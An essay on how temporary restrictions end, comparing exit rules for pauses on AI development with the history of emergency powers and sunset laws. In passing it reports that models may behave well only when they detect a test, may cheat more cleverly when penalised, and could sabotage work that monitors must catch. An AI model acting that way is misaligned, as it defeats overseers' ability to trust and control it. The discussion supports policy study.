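Outsiders can't currently check the scores, which OpenAI calculates on its own code, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). An auditor could fix this by testing every company's models on the same secret text. It is harder to tell whether the monitoring milestone has been met, because nobody has defined it yet. Whether anyone can meet it may depend on how much the limit restricts development. If models changed more slowly, researchers would have more time to learn to monitor them, but companies could keep making them harder to monitor in the later stages of training.

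OpenAI concedes that interpreting the standards will require "some degree of judgment" but doesn't say whose. Diario TI's *El científico jefe de OpenAI pide frenar el escalado de IA* reports that Pachocki wanted outside audits and a role for public bodies in an earlier essay. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) went further and envisaged an international authority that could inspect the most powerful systems. Without some outside body, each company would certify itself, and one that was falling behind could end the limit by announcing that it had met the milestone. Outsiders might not notice when a restriction ended. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, but Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* found it unclear after the November post whether the pause was still in force.

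Some limits would remain even if the monitoring test were met. Altman and Brockman believe that even a perfectly aligned AI could escape human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. They say society must decide how far AI should exceed people. Society can't use perplexity to decide this, because the measure doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about.

### Scientific consensus and public consent

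Other people want society's agreement before anyone builds superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing it until there is both broad scientific consensus that developers will do so safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". It has more than 71,000 signatures. Prince Harry, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Geoffrey Hinton were among the first to sign, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

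The words "not lifted before" make both conditions necessary but not sufficient for lifting the ban. Even if scientists and the public agreed that superintelligence was safe, a government could keep the ban without contradicting the statement.

A survey could measure scientific consensus, but someone would first have to decide which scientists count, how many must agree and what level of risk is acceptable. Agreement among 90% of AI researchers that the chance of catastrophe is below 1%, for example, looks a long way off. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of researchers from top AI conferences, in which 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. The question was about AI in general,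 so opinions could change if someone discovered a convincing safety method.

It's hard to see what evidence would convince nearly everyone. Doctors agree that a drug is safe after trials on people, but the ban would forbid building the system that needs testing. Researchers could rely on theory and on experiments with weaker AI, but a cautious minority could reasonably say that neither was enough.

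Public consent is easier to measure. Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that 64% of people agreed with the statement in the organisers' own polling, and only 5% supported the status quo. Those figures show strong support for a ban, but not what would persuade people to lift it. Many might accept that superintelligence was safe and still oppose it because they expected to lose their jobs. Solving the safety problem might therefore not end the ban. The signatories may be happy with that, since they list consent separately from safety. They also don't say who would certify that either condition holds, and the ban continues until somebody does.

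### A halt led by the United States and China

Scher and his colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit known for its pessimism about aligning superintelligence. They have drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt. It would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. The treaty would also ban research that could lead towards superintelligence.

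The halt would last until AI development was no longer "catastrophically dangerous". Scher and colleagues leave the details open, but they suggest these conditions:

- Alignment researchers have a record of successfully solving problems over several years.
- There is an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work.
- Strong controls exist against the misuse and spread of AI.
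- A globally monitored project exists to develop AI with due caution.

World leaders could add others, such as a solution to mass unemployment or to the concentration of power.

Outsiders could observe a record of solved problems, but it might not be evidence about the systems that matter. Scher and colleagues themselves expect much harder alignment problems to appear only in AI so capable that humanity couldn't recover from a failure. During the halt, researchers could study existing models and small new ones, but success with those wouldn't show that they could solve the harder problems. At some point somebody would have to build a more capable system to find out, which is presumably one purpose of the monitored project.

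Requiring several conditions at once makes a long halt more likely. If governments had an 80% chance of certifying each of the four conditions within 20 years, and those chances were independent, they would have a 41% chance of certifying all four. Scher and colleagues are prepared for the halt to last decades. They think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

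An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its initial members, would govern the agreement. Either country could prolong the halt if lifting it required both to agree, and either could end it by abandoning the agreement. Scher and colleagues foresee that leaders may have to weigh the risk that another country is secretly building superintelligence against the risk of leaving the agreement and building it themselves. The halt could therefore end because the two governments stopped trusting each other, even if none of the conditions for lifting it had been met.

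The limit on computation could also weaken without any decision to lift it. In recent years, the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations five years from now would match one that needs 243 times as many today. To hold capability constant, the Council would have to cut the limit to about 4 × 10²¹, which is below the level at which monitoring would begin. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research partly to prevent this, but if researchers evaded that restriction, the limit would gradually allow more capable models.

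### Seven years

A fixed end date avoids these arguments about evidence. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, a bill from senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would set up a programme in the Department of Energy to test the most advanced AI systems and would bar developers that did not cooperate from deploying them. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Amodei's proposal also uses a time limit, a wait of 60 to 90 days for each new model.

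Everyone can see when seven years have passed, nobody has to certify it, and the programme ends if nobody acts. But the date has nothing to do with the danger. Seven years is generous if Amodei is right that a year or two of safety work would make a big difference, and far too short if Scher and colleagues are right that the work may take decades.

A badly chosen end date would do less harm here than in a ban on training, because the bill mainly requires testing. The bill would also require the department to draft a permanent system of federal oversight for Congress to consider, so the seven years are partly a trial period. If Congress adopted that system, the temporary programme would end by being converted into a permanent one.

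### Trust in the AI system itself

Anthropic has set no date for loosening the restrictions on its own AI systems. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, the company asks Claude not to undermine human oversight during the current stage of AI development. It expects to let AI systems do more on their own as trust in their values and behaviour grows, but it treats giving them irrevocable power as a much larger step.

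Overseers can count how often a model misbehaves, but they can't directly observe whether it is trustworthy. Pachocki expects more capable models to become better at recognising tests. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, says in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) that models sometimes respond to penalties for cheating by cheating more cleverly. A model with a clean record may be trustworthy, or it may behave well only when it detects a test. Running more of the same tests would not show which is true, but examining the model's internal computations might.

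Anthropic profits from more autonomous AI and also decides when its models can be trusted with more autonomy. A limit formally stays until the company loosens it, but people may loosen it in practice without deciding to. Someone who has approved an agent's last thousand requests will probably start approving them without reading them, and then the approval requirement no longer restricts the agent much.

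### Two ways to get the ending wrong

A government can lift a restriction while AI is still dangerous, or keep it long after the danger has passed. Better evidence makes both mistakes less likely. With the same evidence, a stricter test makes the first mistake less likely but the second more likely, because it holds back more models, both dangerous and safe.

Officials will often act on clear evidence. When the evidence is mixed, they tend to disagree or put off the decision, so the restriction ends or continues according to the default set in law. The more likely mistake is lifting the restriction too early if it expires by default, and never lifting it if it continues by default, as happened with some technology bans whose conditions nobody ever met.

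A series of reasonable decisions might produce a permanent restriction, as the earlier illustration of the break-even chance of permanence can show. There, a catastrophe does 1,000 units of harm and a permanent restriction does 100. A government that had to choose between lifting the restriction now and keeping it forever should lift it once the chance of catastrophe fell below 10%. But it can always wait another year. If each year of delay does 5 units of harm, waiting is worthwhile whenever officials expect it to cut the chance of catastrophe by more than half a percentage point. They could easily persuade themselves of that every year, and after 20 years the delays would have done as much harm as a permanent restriction.

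The best argument for keeping a restriction by default is that a government can still lift it later but can't undo a catastrophe. That argument weakens over time if Higgs is right that people organise to defend a control once they depend on it.

Christiano thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to stop at the critical moment. Meeting that criterion would make lifting a restriction less risky. The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill would also last until an institution is in place, in this case a new federal department. If a government could reliably reimpose a restriction within days, lifting it slightly too early would do less harm, at least when there was some warning of the danger.

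### One pause under four exit rules

Suppose Congress pauses the training of models above a certain level of capability and chooses one of these rules for ending the pause:

- Date: it ends after three years unless Congress renews it.
- Monitoring test: it ends when a monitoring system catches at least 99 out of 100 acts of sabotage that testers have planted in a model's work.
- Scientific consensus: it ends when 80% of a panel of researchers agree that training can safely resume.
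- Legislative vote: it ends when Congress passes a law to end it.

In the first scenario, safety research succeeds. After two years, researchers build a monitor that catches 99.5% of planted sabotage. Other teams confirm the result during the third year, and by the end of the fourth, 85% of the panel is convinced.

In the second scenario, the evidence stays mixed. The best monitor catches 95% of planted sabotage, nobody knows how well it would catch sabotage that a model produced without being told to, and the panel remains evenly split.

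| Exit rule | Research succeeds | Evidence stays mixed | Likelier mistake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Date | Ends after three years | Ends after three years, unless Congress renews it | Lifting too early |
| Monitoring test | Ends soon after two years | Continues, unless the monitor passes by luck | Depends on the test |
| Scientific consensus | Ends after four years | Continues indefinitely | Never lifting |
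| Legislative vote | Ends when Congress gets round to it | Continues until a majority wants to end it | Never lifting |

When research succeeds, the end date works well only by luck. If the breakthrough had taken six years, the pause would have ended three years before it. The monitoring test ends the pause soonest, because the new monitor has a 91% chance of passing at its first attempt, but training then resumes before other teams have confirmed the result. The panel waits for that confirmation and for its doubting members to be convinced, which takes about two years longer. Congress could act at any time, but even with 85% of the panel convinced, the bill would have to compete with other business for Congress's time.

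A monitor that misses too much sabotage could still pass the monitoring test by luck if its developers can keep retaking it. A monitor that catches 95% of sabotage has only a 3.7% chance of catching at least 99 of 100 planted acts. But if its developers can try again every month with a new set of acts, its chance of passing at least once is 36% within a year and 74% within three years. Testers could prevent this by limiting the number of attempts, or by planting 1,000 acts and requiring the monitor to catch 990, which it would have almost no chance of doing by luck. But a larger test would not help if real sabotage looked different from the planted acts.

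The pause could end under the legislative rule for reasons that have little to do with safety, such as an election or an impressive new Chinese model. Under the date rule, those who want to continue the pause have to win a vote when the evidence doesn't clearly support them.

Congress could also combine a date with the panel's judgement. The pause might end after three years unless 80% of the panel found that training was still dangerous. An evenly split panel would then let the pause end, whereas under the consensus rule the same split would keep it going indefinitely. The burden of persuading the rest of the panel would therefore shift from the researchers who think training is safe to those who think it is still dangerous.

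## How often emergency powers end

The largest body of evidence on whether temporary powers end comes from states of emergency, which are formal declarations that temporarily give the executive extra powers. Governments have declared hundreds of them in recent decades. Nine out of ten constitutions provide for them, and at least 137 countries declared one between 1985 and 2019, according to *State of Emergency*, a 2024 book by the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt.

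Most of the research is about whether emergencies harm democracy, and much less is about how long emergency powers last, so anyone who wants a figure for their duration has to assemble one from separate sources.

### Sixty democracies

In *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), the political scientists Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016. They found that a democracy was 59% more likely to erode under a state of emergency than without one.

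Lührmann and Rooney explain their method in *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (Good Authority, 2019). They measured decline using data from V-Dem, a project that asks more than 3,000 experts to assess the state of democracy in their countries. The experts' answers showed 54 cases in which a democracy eroded substantially or broke down. Some were sudden, such as military coups, but in most an elected ruler gradually removed the constraints on his own power. They combined these cases with records of declared emergencies from two sources, then estimated how much more likely a decline was when an emergency was in force, allowing for other influences, such as economic development and inequality.

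The 59% is a relative increase, and the absolute risk is small. Sixty democracies observed for 43 years would give 2,580 country-years, so 54 declines would be a rate of about 2% a year. The true rate is somewhat higher because some of these countries were not democracies for the whole period. If a democracy's risk of starting to decline were 2% a year without an emergency, a 59% increase would raise it to about 3.2% in an emergency year.

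Lührmann and Rooney also report that 86% of the declines that coincided with an emergency ended in the collapse of democracy. This figure covers only countries that were already in serious decline, so it is not the share of all emergencies that end in collapse.

The second edition, published in April 2020 as *Autocratization by Decree*, raised the figure from 59% to 75%. Both editions cover 60 democracies over the same years, so the increase probably comes from a change in how Lührmann and Rooney coded the cases or built the model. On the 2% assumption, the revision raises the estimated annual risk under an emergency from 3.2% to 3.5%, which makes little practical difference. But the figure changed this much without any new years of data, which is a reason not to rely heavily on either number.

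### Symptom or cause

A state of emergency can be a symptom of democratic decline and can also make it worse. The two are hard to separate statistically, because a leader who already wants to dismantle democracy has more reason to declare an emergency and would do a lot of damage even without one.

A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose researchers observe 2,000 country-years, and declaring an emergency has no effect on the chance of democratic decline. Leaders who want to dismantle democracy govern for 200 of those years, declare an emergency in a quarter of them, and cause a decline in one year out of ten. Other leaders govern for the remaining 1,800 years, declare an emergency in a tenth of them, and see a decline in one year out of a hundred. On average, the 230 emergency years then contain 6.8 declines (3.0%) and the 1,770 other years contain 31.2 (1.8%). The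 researchers would find that decline was 68% more likely under an emergency, which is between the two published figures, even though the emergencies caused none of the difference. Controlling for economic development and inequality would not remove the problem, because neither measures what a leader intends.

The crisis itself could also cause democratic decline. A coup attempt or an insurgency may damage a democracy directly and also lead the government to declare an emergency.

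In *The abuse of emergency provisions*, Patrick Peltz, a political scientist at the University of Hamburg, examined consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018. He found that emergencies declared after domestic man-made events were associated with democratic decline, while those declared after natural disasters were not. Leaders cannot cause natural disasters, so their intentions are less likely to affect the results for those emergencies. If emergency powers alone were enough to damage a democracy, some decline should also appear after natural disasters. The result therefore suggests that leaders' intentions, or the crisis itself, explain much of the association between emergencies and democratic decline. But governments may also use narrower powers after a flood than after a riot.

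Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *This time is different?*, report less reassuring evidence about disasters from their earlier work: the easier it is for a government to declare an emergency after a disaster, the more human rights suffer. They also found that more people die in a disaster of a given size where the constitution gives the executive more emergency power. They infer that leaders use the powers for their own advantage. But countries that grant such powers may also be worse prepared for disasters, in which case the powers would not explain the deaths.

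Lührmann and Rooney's study is also limited as evidence on whether restrictions end, because it measures democratic decline rather than whether emergency powers stay in force. A country can remain democratic and keep an emergency power forever. An emergency can also end while its effects continue. Turkey's state of emergency lasted from 2016 to 2018, and under its cover the government replaced the parliamentary system with a presidential one. President Erdoğan has since governed by decree under the new constitution without needing a state of emergency.

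### Rules for starting and rules for stopping

*Emergency powers in democratic states* (Rooney, 2019) introduced a dataset of the formal rules on how institutions change during an emergency, covering every democracy from 1800 to 2012. Rooney had examined 147 constitutions and more than 500 amendments for his thesis, *Emergency Powers in Democratic States and the Outbreak of Conflict*, which argues that leaders may invite crises to obtain the powers that come with them.

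Bjørnskov and Voigt built a two-part index of emergency powers. One part measures how hard it is to declare an emergency, based on who can declare it, who has to approve, and how many grounds the constitution allows. The other measures what powers the executive gains, such as dissolving parliament, suspending rights, seizing property or censoring the media. Their 2024 paper, *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?*, finds that where declaring an emergency is easier, governments declare more of them after natural disasters, but not in response to political turmoil. A strict procedure may therefore discourage a government that finds an emergency convenient but do little to stop one that feels threatened.

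Constitutions cover how emergencies end in much less detail than how they begin. *Permanent Emergency*, a 2026 Temple University article on a student law journal's site, calls this an "exit problem" because the provisions specify who can declare an emergency, when and how, but don't adequately deal with how it should end.

Governments mostly seem to respect constitutional limits on how long an emergency can last. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) identified 115 unlawful emergencies among 853 declarations, or 13.5%. It counted an emergency as unlawful if the government declared it improperly, broke the rules during it, or kept it going beyond the constitutional maximum, so at most 13.5% outlasted their legal term. The figure does not show how long emergencies last when governments lawfully renew them year after year, or when the constitution sets no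 maximum.

Autocratic governments broke the rules more often than democratic ones. According to the revised version in the 2024 book, *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, emergencies that followed political turmoil were more likely to be unlawful than those that followed natural disasters. Emergencies were also more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them, which is awkward for anyone who shares Rossiter's faith in outside approval. Perhaps governments in a hurry skip the second chamber's approval, which makes an otherwise ordinary emergency unlawful.

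### How fast rights come back

*Returning to the Status Quo Ante?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) is the closest thing to a direct study of whether emergency powers end. It measures how quickly countries returned to their pre-emergency institutional quality and civil liberties. Across 850 emergencies, "a fair share" of countries returned very rapidly, but those with certain political characteristics took a very long time and in practice might never return.

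Emergency powers took longer to end where the constitution gives the executive more power during an emergency. This is consistent with leaders holding on to powers they find useful, and gives some support to Higgs's ratchet. It also suggests that larger temporary powers are less likely to end. In the earlier illustration of the break-even chance of permanence, a more powerful regime would then be more likely to become permanent and would also cause a larger loss if it did.

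"A fair share" is imprecise, and the study measures the state of rights in a country, not whether a particular power is still in law. Rights can recover while a power remains in law but unused, or stay low because the country was getting worse for other reasons.

### The pandemic

In early 2020, most of the world's governments faced COVID-19 within weeks of one another. By 10 May, 99 sovereign governments, about half of the total, had declared a state of emergency. These declarations are useful for measuring how long emergency powers last, because researchers can follow the whole group from the start instead of picking cases afterwards.

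*Pandemic states of emergency* (2022), published by the democracy organisation International IDEA, counts up to 93 countries under an emergency in March 2020 and an average of 51 after 1 July. Its count differs from Bjørnskov and Voigt's. On a typical day after 1 July, at least 42 of the original 93 countries, or 45%, were no longer under an emergency. Many of these emergencies ended within about four months. After August 2020 the number of countries under an emergency hardly fell, partly because governments kept renewing their emergencies and partly because some that had ended one declared a second, and in a few cases a third or fourth. The later waves of infection were much larger than the first, so many of the renewals may have been justified.

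The American states are a smaller group with a known outcome. Every state declared an emergency in early 2020, and the endings went as follows:

| Date | States still under a Covid emergency |
| --- | --- |
| Early 2020 | 50 |
| 30 April 2021 | 48, after Alaska and North Dakota ended theirs |
| Late February 2022 | 25 |
| Mid-May 2022 | About 15 |
| 22 May 2023 | 0 |

The figures for 2021 and February 2022 come from Ballotpedia's *COVID-19 emergency orders still active in 25 states* (2022), the one for May 2022 from Pew Charitable Trusts' *Most States Have Ended Their COVID Health Emergencies* (2022), and the last from Network for Public Health Law's *State Emergency Declarations* (2023). Not all of them cover quite the same kind of declaration, and some governors ended an emergency and later declared another, as Maryland's did. The overall pattern is still clear, with half of the states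 under an emergency after nearly two years and none after a little more than three.

Politics affected when states ended their emergencies. In February 2022, emergencies were still active in 12 of the 14 states where Democrats controlled the governorship and both houses of the legislature, but in only 8 of the 23 where Republicans did. The virus is unlikely to explain a difference that large. Governors facing much the same danger disagreed for a year or more about whether it was over. Similar disagreement is likely over an AI restriction that depends on an official's judgement.

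Counts of declared emergencies also miss governments that never declared one. India imposed a strict national lockdown by executive decree, without involving its parliament, and Argentina's president issued about 50 emergency decrees. Bjørnskov and Voigt find that many governments used decrees instead of declaring an emergency. If decrees last longer because nobody has to renew them, the figures for declared emergencies understate how long temporary powers last.

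Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) find in *Covid and the Constitution* that democracies were substantially more likely to have unlawful emergencies during the pandemic, the reverse of the earlier pattern. The risk of unlawful behaviour was also higher in countries with a stronger rule of law and in those with more permissive emergency provisions. Governments that had behaved well in ordinary crises may have been unprepared for one of this size.

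### France, Canada and Hungary

France declared a state of emergency on the night of the Paris attacks of 13 November 2015. A 1955 law let the government impose one for twelve days on its own, but parliament had to vote on any extension. Parliament extended the emergency six times. Police could search homes without a judge's permission, and the interior minister could confine people to their homes.

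France's emergency ended on 1 November 2017, just after a new counter-terrorism law had brought milder versions of several of these powers into ordinary law. Officials could now confine a suspect to a town instead of a house, and they needed a judge's approval to search a home. They could also close places of worship and set up security zones around events. Parliament set these measures to expire at the end of 2020, postponed the expiry to July 2021, and then made them permanent. A count of emergencies would record this one as ending after two years, but some of its powers are still in force in milder form. Because the new law added real safeguards, the outcome was partly a conversion of emergency powers into ordinary law and partly their replacement by a milder regime.

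Canada's government invoked the Emergencies Act on 14 February 2022, after protesters against Covid rules had used trucks to block central Ottawa and several border crossings. It banned the blockades and let banks freeze protesters' accounts without a court order. Police cleared central Ottawa within a week. The House of Commons confirmed the emergency on 21 February. The government revoked it on 23 February, after nine days, while the Senate was still debating it.

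Canada's law gave the government reasons to end the emergency quickly. The emergency would have expired after 30 days, both houses had to vote on it, and an independent inquiry had to follow. But it probably mattered at least as much that everyone could see the trucks had gone. A prompt end doesn't show that an emergency was lawful. The inquiry later concluded that the government had met the legal threshold for an emergency, but a federal judge ruled in 2024 that it had not.

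Hungary's government declared a "state of danger" over Covid on 11 March 2020. Under the constitution, its emergency decrees lapsed after 15 days unless parliament extended them. On 30 March parliament approved extensions in advance for as long as the state of danger lasted. *Pandemic Backsliding* (Lührmann, Edgell and Maerz, 2020) says this let the prime minister, Viktor Orbán, rule by decree indefinitely.

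Hungary's first Covid emergency formally ended in June 2020, which surprised some critics, but the government declared another in November. In May 2022, shortly before the Covid emergency was due to expire, parliament amended the constitution to allow a state of danger because of a war in a neighbouring country, and the government declared one over Ukraine. A separate emergency over migration dates from 2015. *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* (Dagan and Benvenisty, Israel Democracy Institute, March 2026), the source for this account, reports that the government has often used its emergency powers for purposes unrelated to the crisis at hand. The succession of emergencies that began in 2015 was still continuing when the paper was published.

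Orbán's party had the two-thirds majority it needed to amend the constitution, so it could change any limit on its power. French governments had to ask parliament for each extension and got every one, with broad support. Of the three governments, only Canada's gave the powers back early. It was also the only one facing an emergency with an obvious end point, which terrorism and the danger from advanced AI both lack.

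### Why famous cases mislead

The cases of France, Canada and Hungary show how emergencies can end. They are not evidence of how often each ending occurs, because writers choose them for what they illustrate.

Emergency powers that lapse quietly are easy to forget. Few people outside Iowa remember that its governor ended the state's Covid emergency on 15 February 2022. Suppose 100 governments each declare an emergency, and 90 of these lapse while 10 become permanent. If writers later mention nine of the permanent ones but only nine of the 90 that lapsed, their readers would conclude that half of all emergencies never end, when the true figure is 10%.

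Dagan and Benvenisty's study describes in some detail how leaders use emergencies to weaken a democracy, but its design prevents it from showing how likely that is. They chose five countries (South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey) that had been stable democracies for at least 15 years and then declined substantially, so a country that used emergency powers and remained a healthy democracy could not have entered the sample. They acknowledge that many democracies have come through emergencies without breaking down. Even in South Korea, one of the five, the president who declared martial law in December 2024 had to abandon it after a single night and later lost his office.

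The bias can also run the other way, as it probably does in the Roman accounts of the early dictators.

### What base rate the data support

Pandemic emergencies usually come to a formal end. All 50 American states ended theirs within about three years, and at least two-fifths of the countries under an emergency in March 2020 had left it within months, though some later returned. No dataset described here gives the share of emergencies of all kinds that ended within any particular time, or the share of emergency powers that passed into permanent law. A sceptic about temporary AI restrictions would most want the second figure. Finding it would require following each power separately, because a single declaration can contain a dozen powers and, as in France, they can have different fates.

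Even a perfect record of emergencies ending would not rule out a small risk of permanence. In the main example given earlier, the break-even chance of permanence was 15%, or 1.5% if permanence would be as bad as the catastrophe. If each state's Covid emergency had independently had a 15% chance of never ending, all 50 would have ended only about 0.03% of the time, so the record is strong evidence against a risk that high. With a 1.5% chance, all 50 would have ended 47% of the time, so we can't tell from the record whether the risk was 1.5% or zero. The states are also much weaker evidence than 50 separate cases would be, because they all faced the same virus and got the same vaccines.

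Covid restrictions may also be the wrong comparison, because they affected nearly every voter every day, and the danger became less frightening as people acquired immunity. A ban on training large AI models would directly affect a few companies. If the ban followed an attack by AI agents, the emergency would also be more like the man-made emergencies in Peltz's data than the natural disasters, and it was after the man-made emergencies that democracies declined.

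## Whether expiry dates end powers

Laws with a sunset clause are easier to track than states of emergency because the legislature has to vote on each renewal. Some powers granted by these laws have lapsed, but legislatures that usually support the government tend to renew them, and several governments have kept a power in force past its expiry date.

### Who has to win the vote

Without an expiry date, people who want to end a power must repeal the law behind it. With one, the people who want to keep the power must pass a new law. The difference is largest where several bodies have to agree. In the United States a bill normally needs the House, the Senate and the president. Suppose each has a 60% chance of wanting to keep a power, independently of the others. A permanent law then survives 94% of the time, because repeal needs all three to want it gone. A law that expires survives only 22%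 of the time, because renewal needs all three to want it kept. (This ignores veto overrides, and also bargaining, which saves many laws in practice.)

The legal scholar Jacob Gersen gives several reasons why legislatures put expiry dates in laws (*Temporary Legislation*, 2007). A temporary law is often easier to pass, since opponents of a permanent law may accept one that lasts three years. It also lets lawmakers respond to a new danger while the public is frightened and leave the long-term decision until they know more. Gersen therefore thinks temporary laws should be the normal response to new and poorly understood risks, a description that fits the risks of advanced AI.

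Expiry dates also shift bargaining power. A majority that sets one forces a later Congress to take up the subject, but the later majority can then rewrite the law. In 1992, expiring laws significantly constrained the agendas of about 56% of committee chairs. Congress gains power over agencies, which risk losing their authority if they ignore its wishes. Lobbyists have more reason to be honest, because they will need the same legislators again at the next deadline. That incentive could be useful with AI companies, which know much more about their models than Congress does.

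A lobby loses less by accepting an expiry date if the law is likely to be renewed. In Gersen's notation, a permanent law that brings a benefit of v every year is worth v/(1 − δ), where δ is the present value of receiving one unit a year from now. If v is 1 and δ is 0.9, a permanent law is worth 10, and a three-year law that is not renewed is worth 2.71. If the lobby expects a 90% chance of renewal every three years, the temporary law is worth about 7.9 (an illustrative extension of Gersen's formula).

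Gersen's main case fits this well. After the attacks of September 2001, insurers stopped covering terrorism and lobbied for the government to share the risk. The market had largely recovered by the time Congress agreed to do so in 2002, for three years. Congress has since extended the programme four times, most recently in 2019, to the end of 2027. Higgs would have predicted these extensions for a programme with well-organised beneficiaries.

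A company under a restriction has the opposite interest. Gersen warns that people may put off expensive changes if they expect a law to lapse, so an AI company facing a three-year pause might keep its chips and staff ready for the day it ends. But *After the sunset*, an article on temporary laws, argues that they can keep influencing behaviour after they expire. For example, a company that had built a good safety team to comply might keep it.

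Legal scholars disagree about whether the clauses help. Kysar (2011), in *Lasting legislation*, argues that they harm the political process and don't tend to give lawmakers better information. Fagan and Faure (2011), in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars*, reply that her argument is persuasive for tax law but she applies it too broadly. Gersen himself accepts that Congress may ignore better information when it has it. For instance, Congress kept a hiring tax credit despite extensive evidence that the credit had little effect on whom employers hired.

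*The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* predicts that renewal depends on whether the legislators with the deciding votes could accept the permanent policy that would apply after a lapse. Terrorism laws give some chance to check this, because they differ in what would apply if they lapsed.

### Twenty-five years of a temporary British law

Bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people on 21 November 1974. Eight days later the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act became law. The government could now ban the IRA and exclude suspects from Great Britain, and the police could hold people for up to seven days without charge if the Home Secretary approved. The Home Secretary, Roy Jenkins, called the powers draconian. They would lapse after six months unless Parliament renewed them.

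Parliament renewed the powers every time. It passed new versions of the Act in 1976, 1984 and 1989, each with "Temporary Provisions" still in the title. From 1976 the renewal vote came only once a year, and MPs could accept or reject a renewal but not amend it. Governments won these votes even in the years when Labour, which had introduced the Act, opposed renewal. If each of 20 votes had carried an independent 10% chance of defeat, the powers would have had only a 12% chance of surviving them all. The real chance of defeat was probably much lower, because a British government normally controls the House of Commons.

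The Terrorism Act 2000 then replaced the temporary law with a permanent one, two years after the Good Friday Agreement largely settled the conflict in Northern Ireland. The new Act covered terrorism for any political, religious or ideological cause. But the government had let the exclusion power lapse in 1998, and judges now decided whether police could hold a suspect for longer. The annual vote may have encouraged these changes, but the European Court of Human Rights had also ruled against Britain over detention.

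### Two American surveillance powers

About half of the powers in the USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 were set to expire at the end of 2005. After a short extension, Congress renewed most of them in March 2006, as Gersen recounts, and made 14 of the 16 expiring provisions permanent. One of the two exceptions was section 215, which let the FBI obtain business records and other "tangible things" with an order from a secret court.

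Congress extended section 215 several more times before Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using it to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. In May 2015 an appeals court ruled that the section did not authorise this. Congress let the power lapse for a day in June, then renewed it in a narrower form that ended the bulk collection. The narrower version lapsed in March 2020 because the House and Senate had not agreed on a renewal. An attempt to revive it failed in May, when President Trump threatened a veto.

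The expiry date helped the reformers a good deal, because they could win by withholding their votes instead of passing a repeal that the president might veto. But it did little to produce the information that changed people's minds. Congress had renewed the section in 2006, 2010 and 2011 while most of the public knew nothing about the phone records, and the public later learned about them from a leak.

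The government also lost less power in the 2020 lapse than it seemed to, which fits the prediction about fallbacks. An older and narrower power over business records came back into force, investigators could still use section 215 in cases they had already opened, and the NSA had abandoned the phone-records programme the year before.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act mattered much more to the agencies. It lets them collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without an individual warrant. The agencies also pick up messages from Americans in touch with those foreigners, and the FBI can search these without a warrant. Congress created the power in 2008 and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The 2024 renewal set an expiry date of 20 April 2026.

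The Los Angeles Times' *Senate extends surveillance powers until April 30* (2026) reports that, as that deadline approached, House leaders tried a five-year renewal and then an 18-month one. Both failed, and shortly after two in the morning they settled for a ten-day extension. At the end of the month Congress passed another extension, for 45 days. The House had meanwhile passed a three-year renewal that would have required FBI lawyers to approve searches for Americans' information and set prison terms of up to five years for misuse. According to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026), that bill had no chance in the Senate because the House had attached an unrelated ban on a government digital currency.

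Section 702 lapsed on 12 June, mainly because of an argument about who would run it. Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a mortgage official, as acting director of national intelligence, and even Democrats who strongly supported the programme refused to extend it for him. Few of them thought the danger from terrorists or foreign spies had passed. The House rejected another short extension by 218 votes to 198, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026).

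Collection continued anyway. Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* explains that orders issued under the section stay in force until they expire on their own dates. The surveillance court had approved the programme for another year in March, so the agencies can keep collecting until 17 March 2027. Some members of Congress worried that companies would stop cooperating. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, argued that a company that did so would risk heavy fines. In November the new intelligence director, Jay Clayton, testified that the amount collected had not fallen substantially, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*

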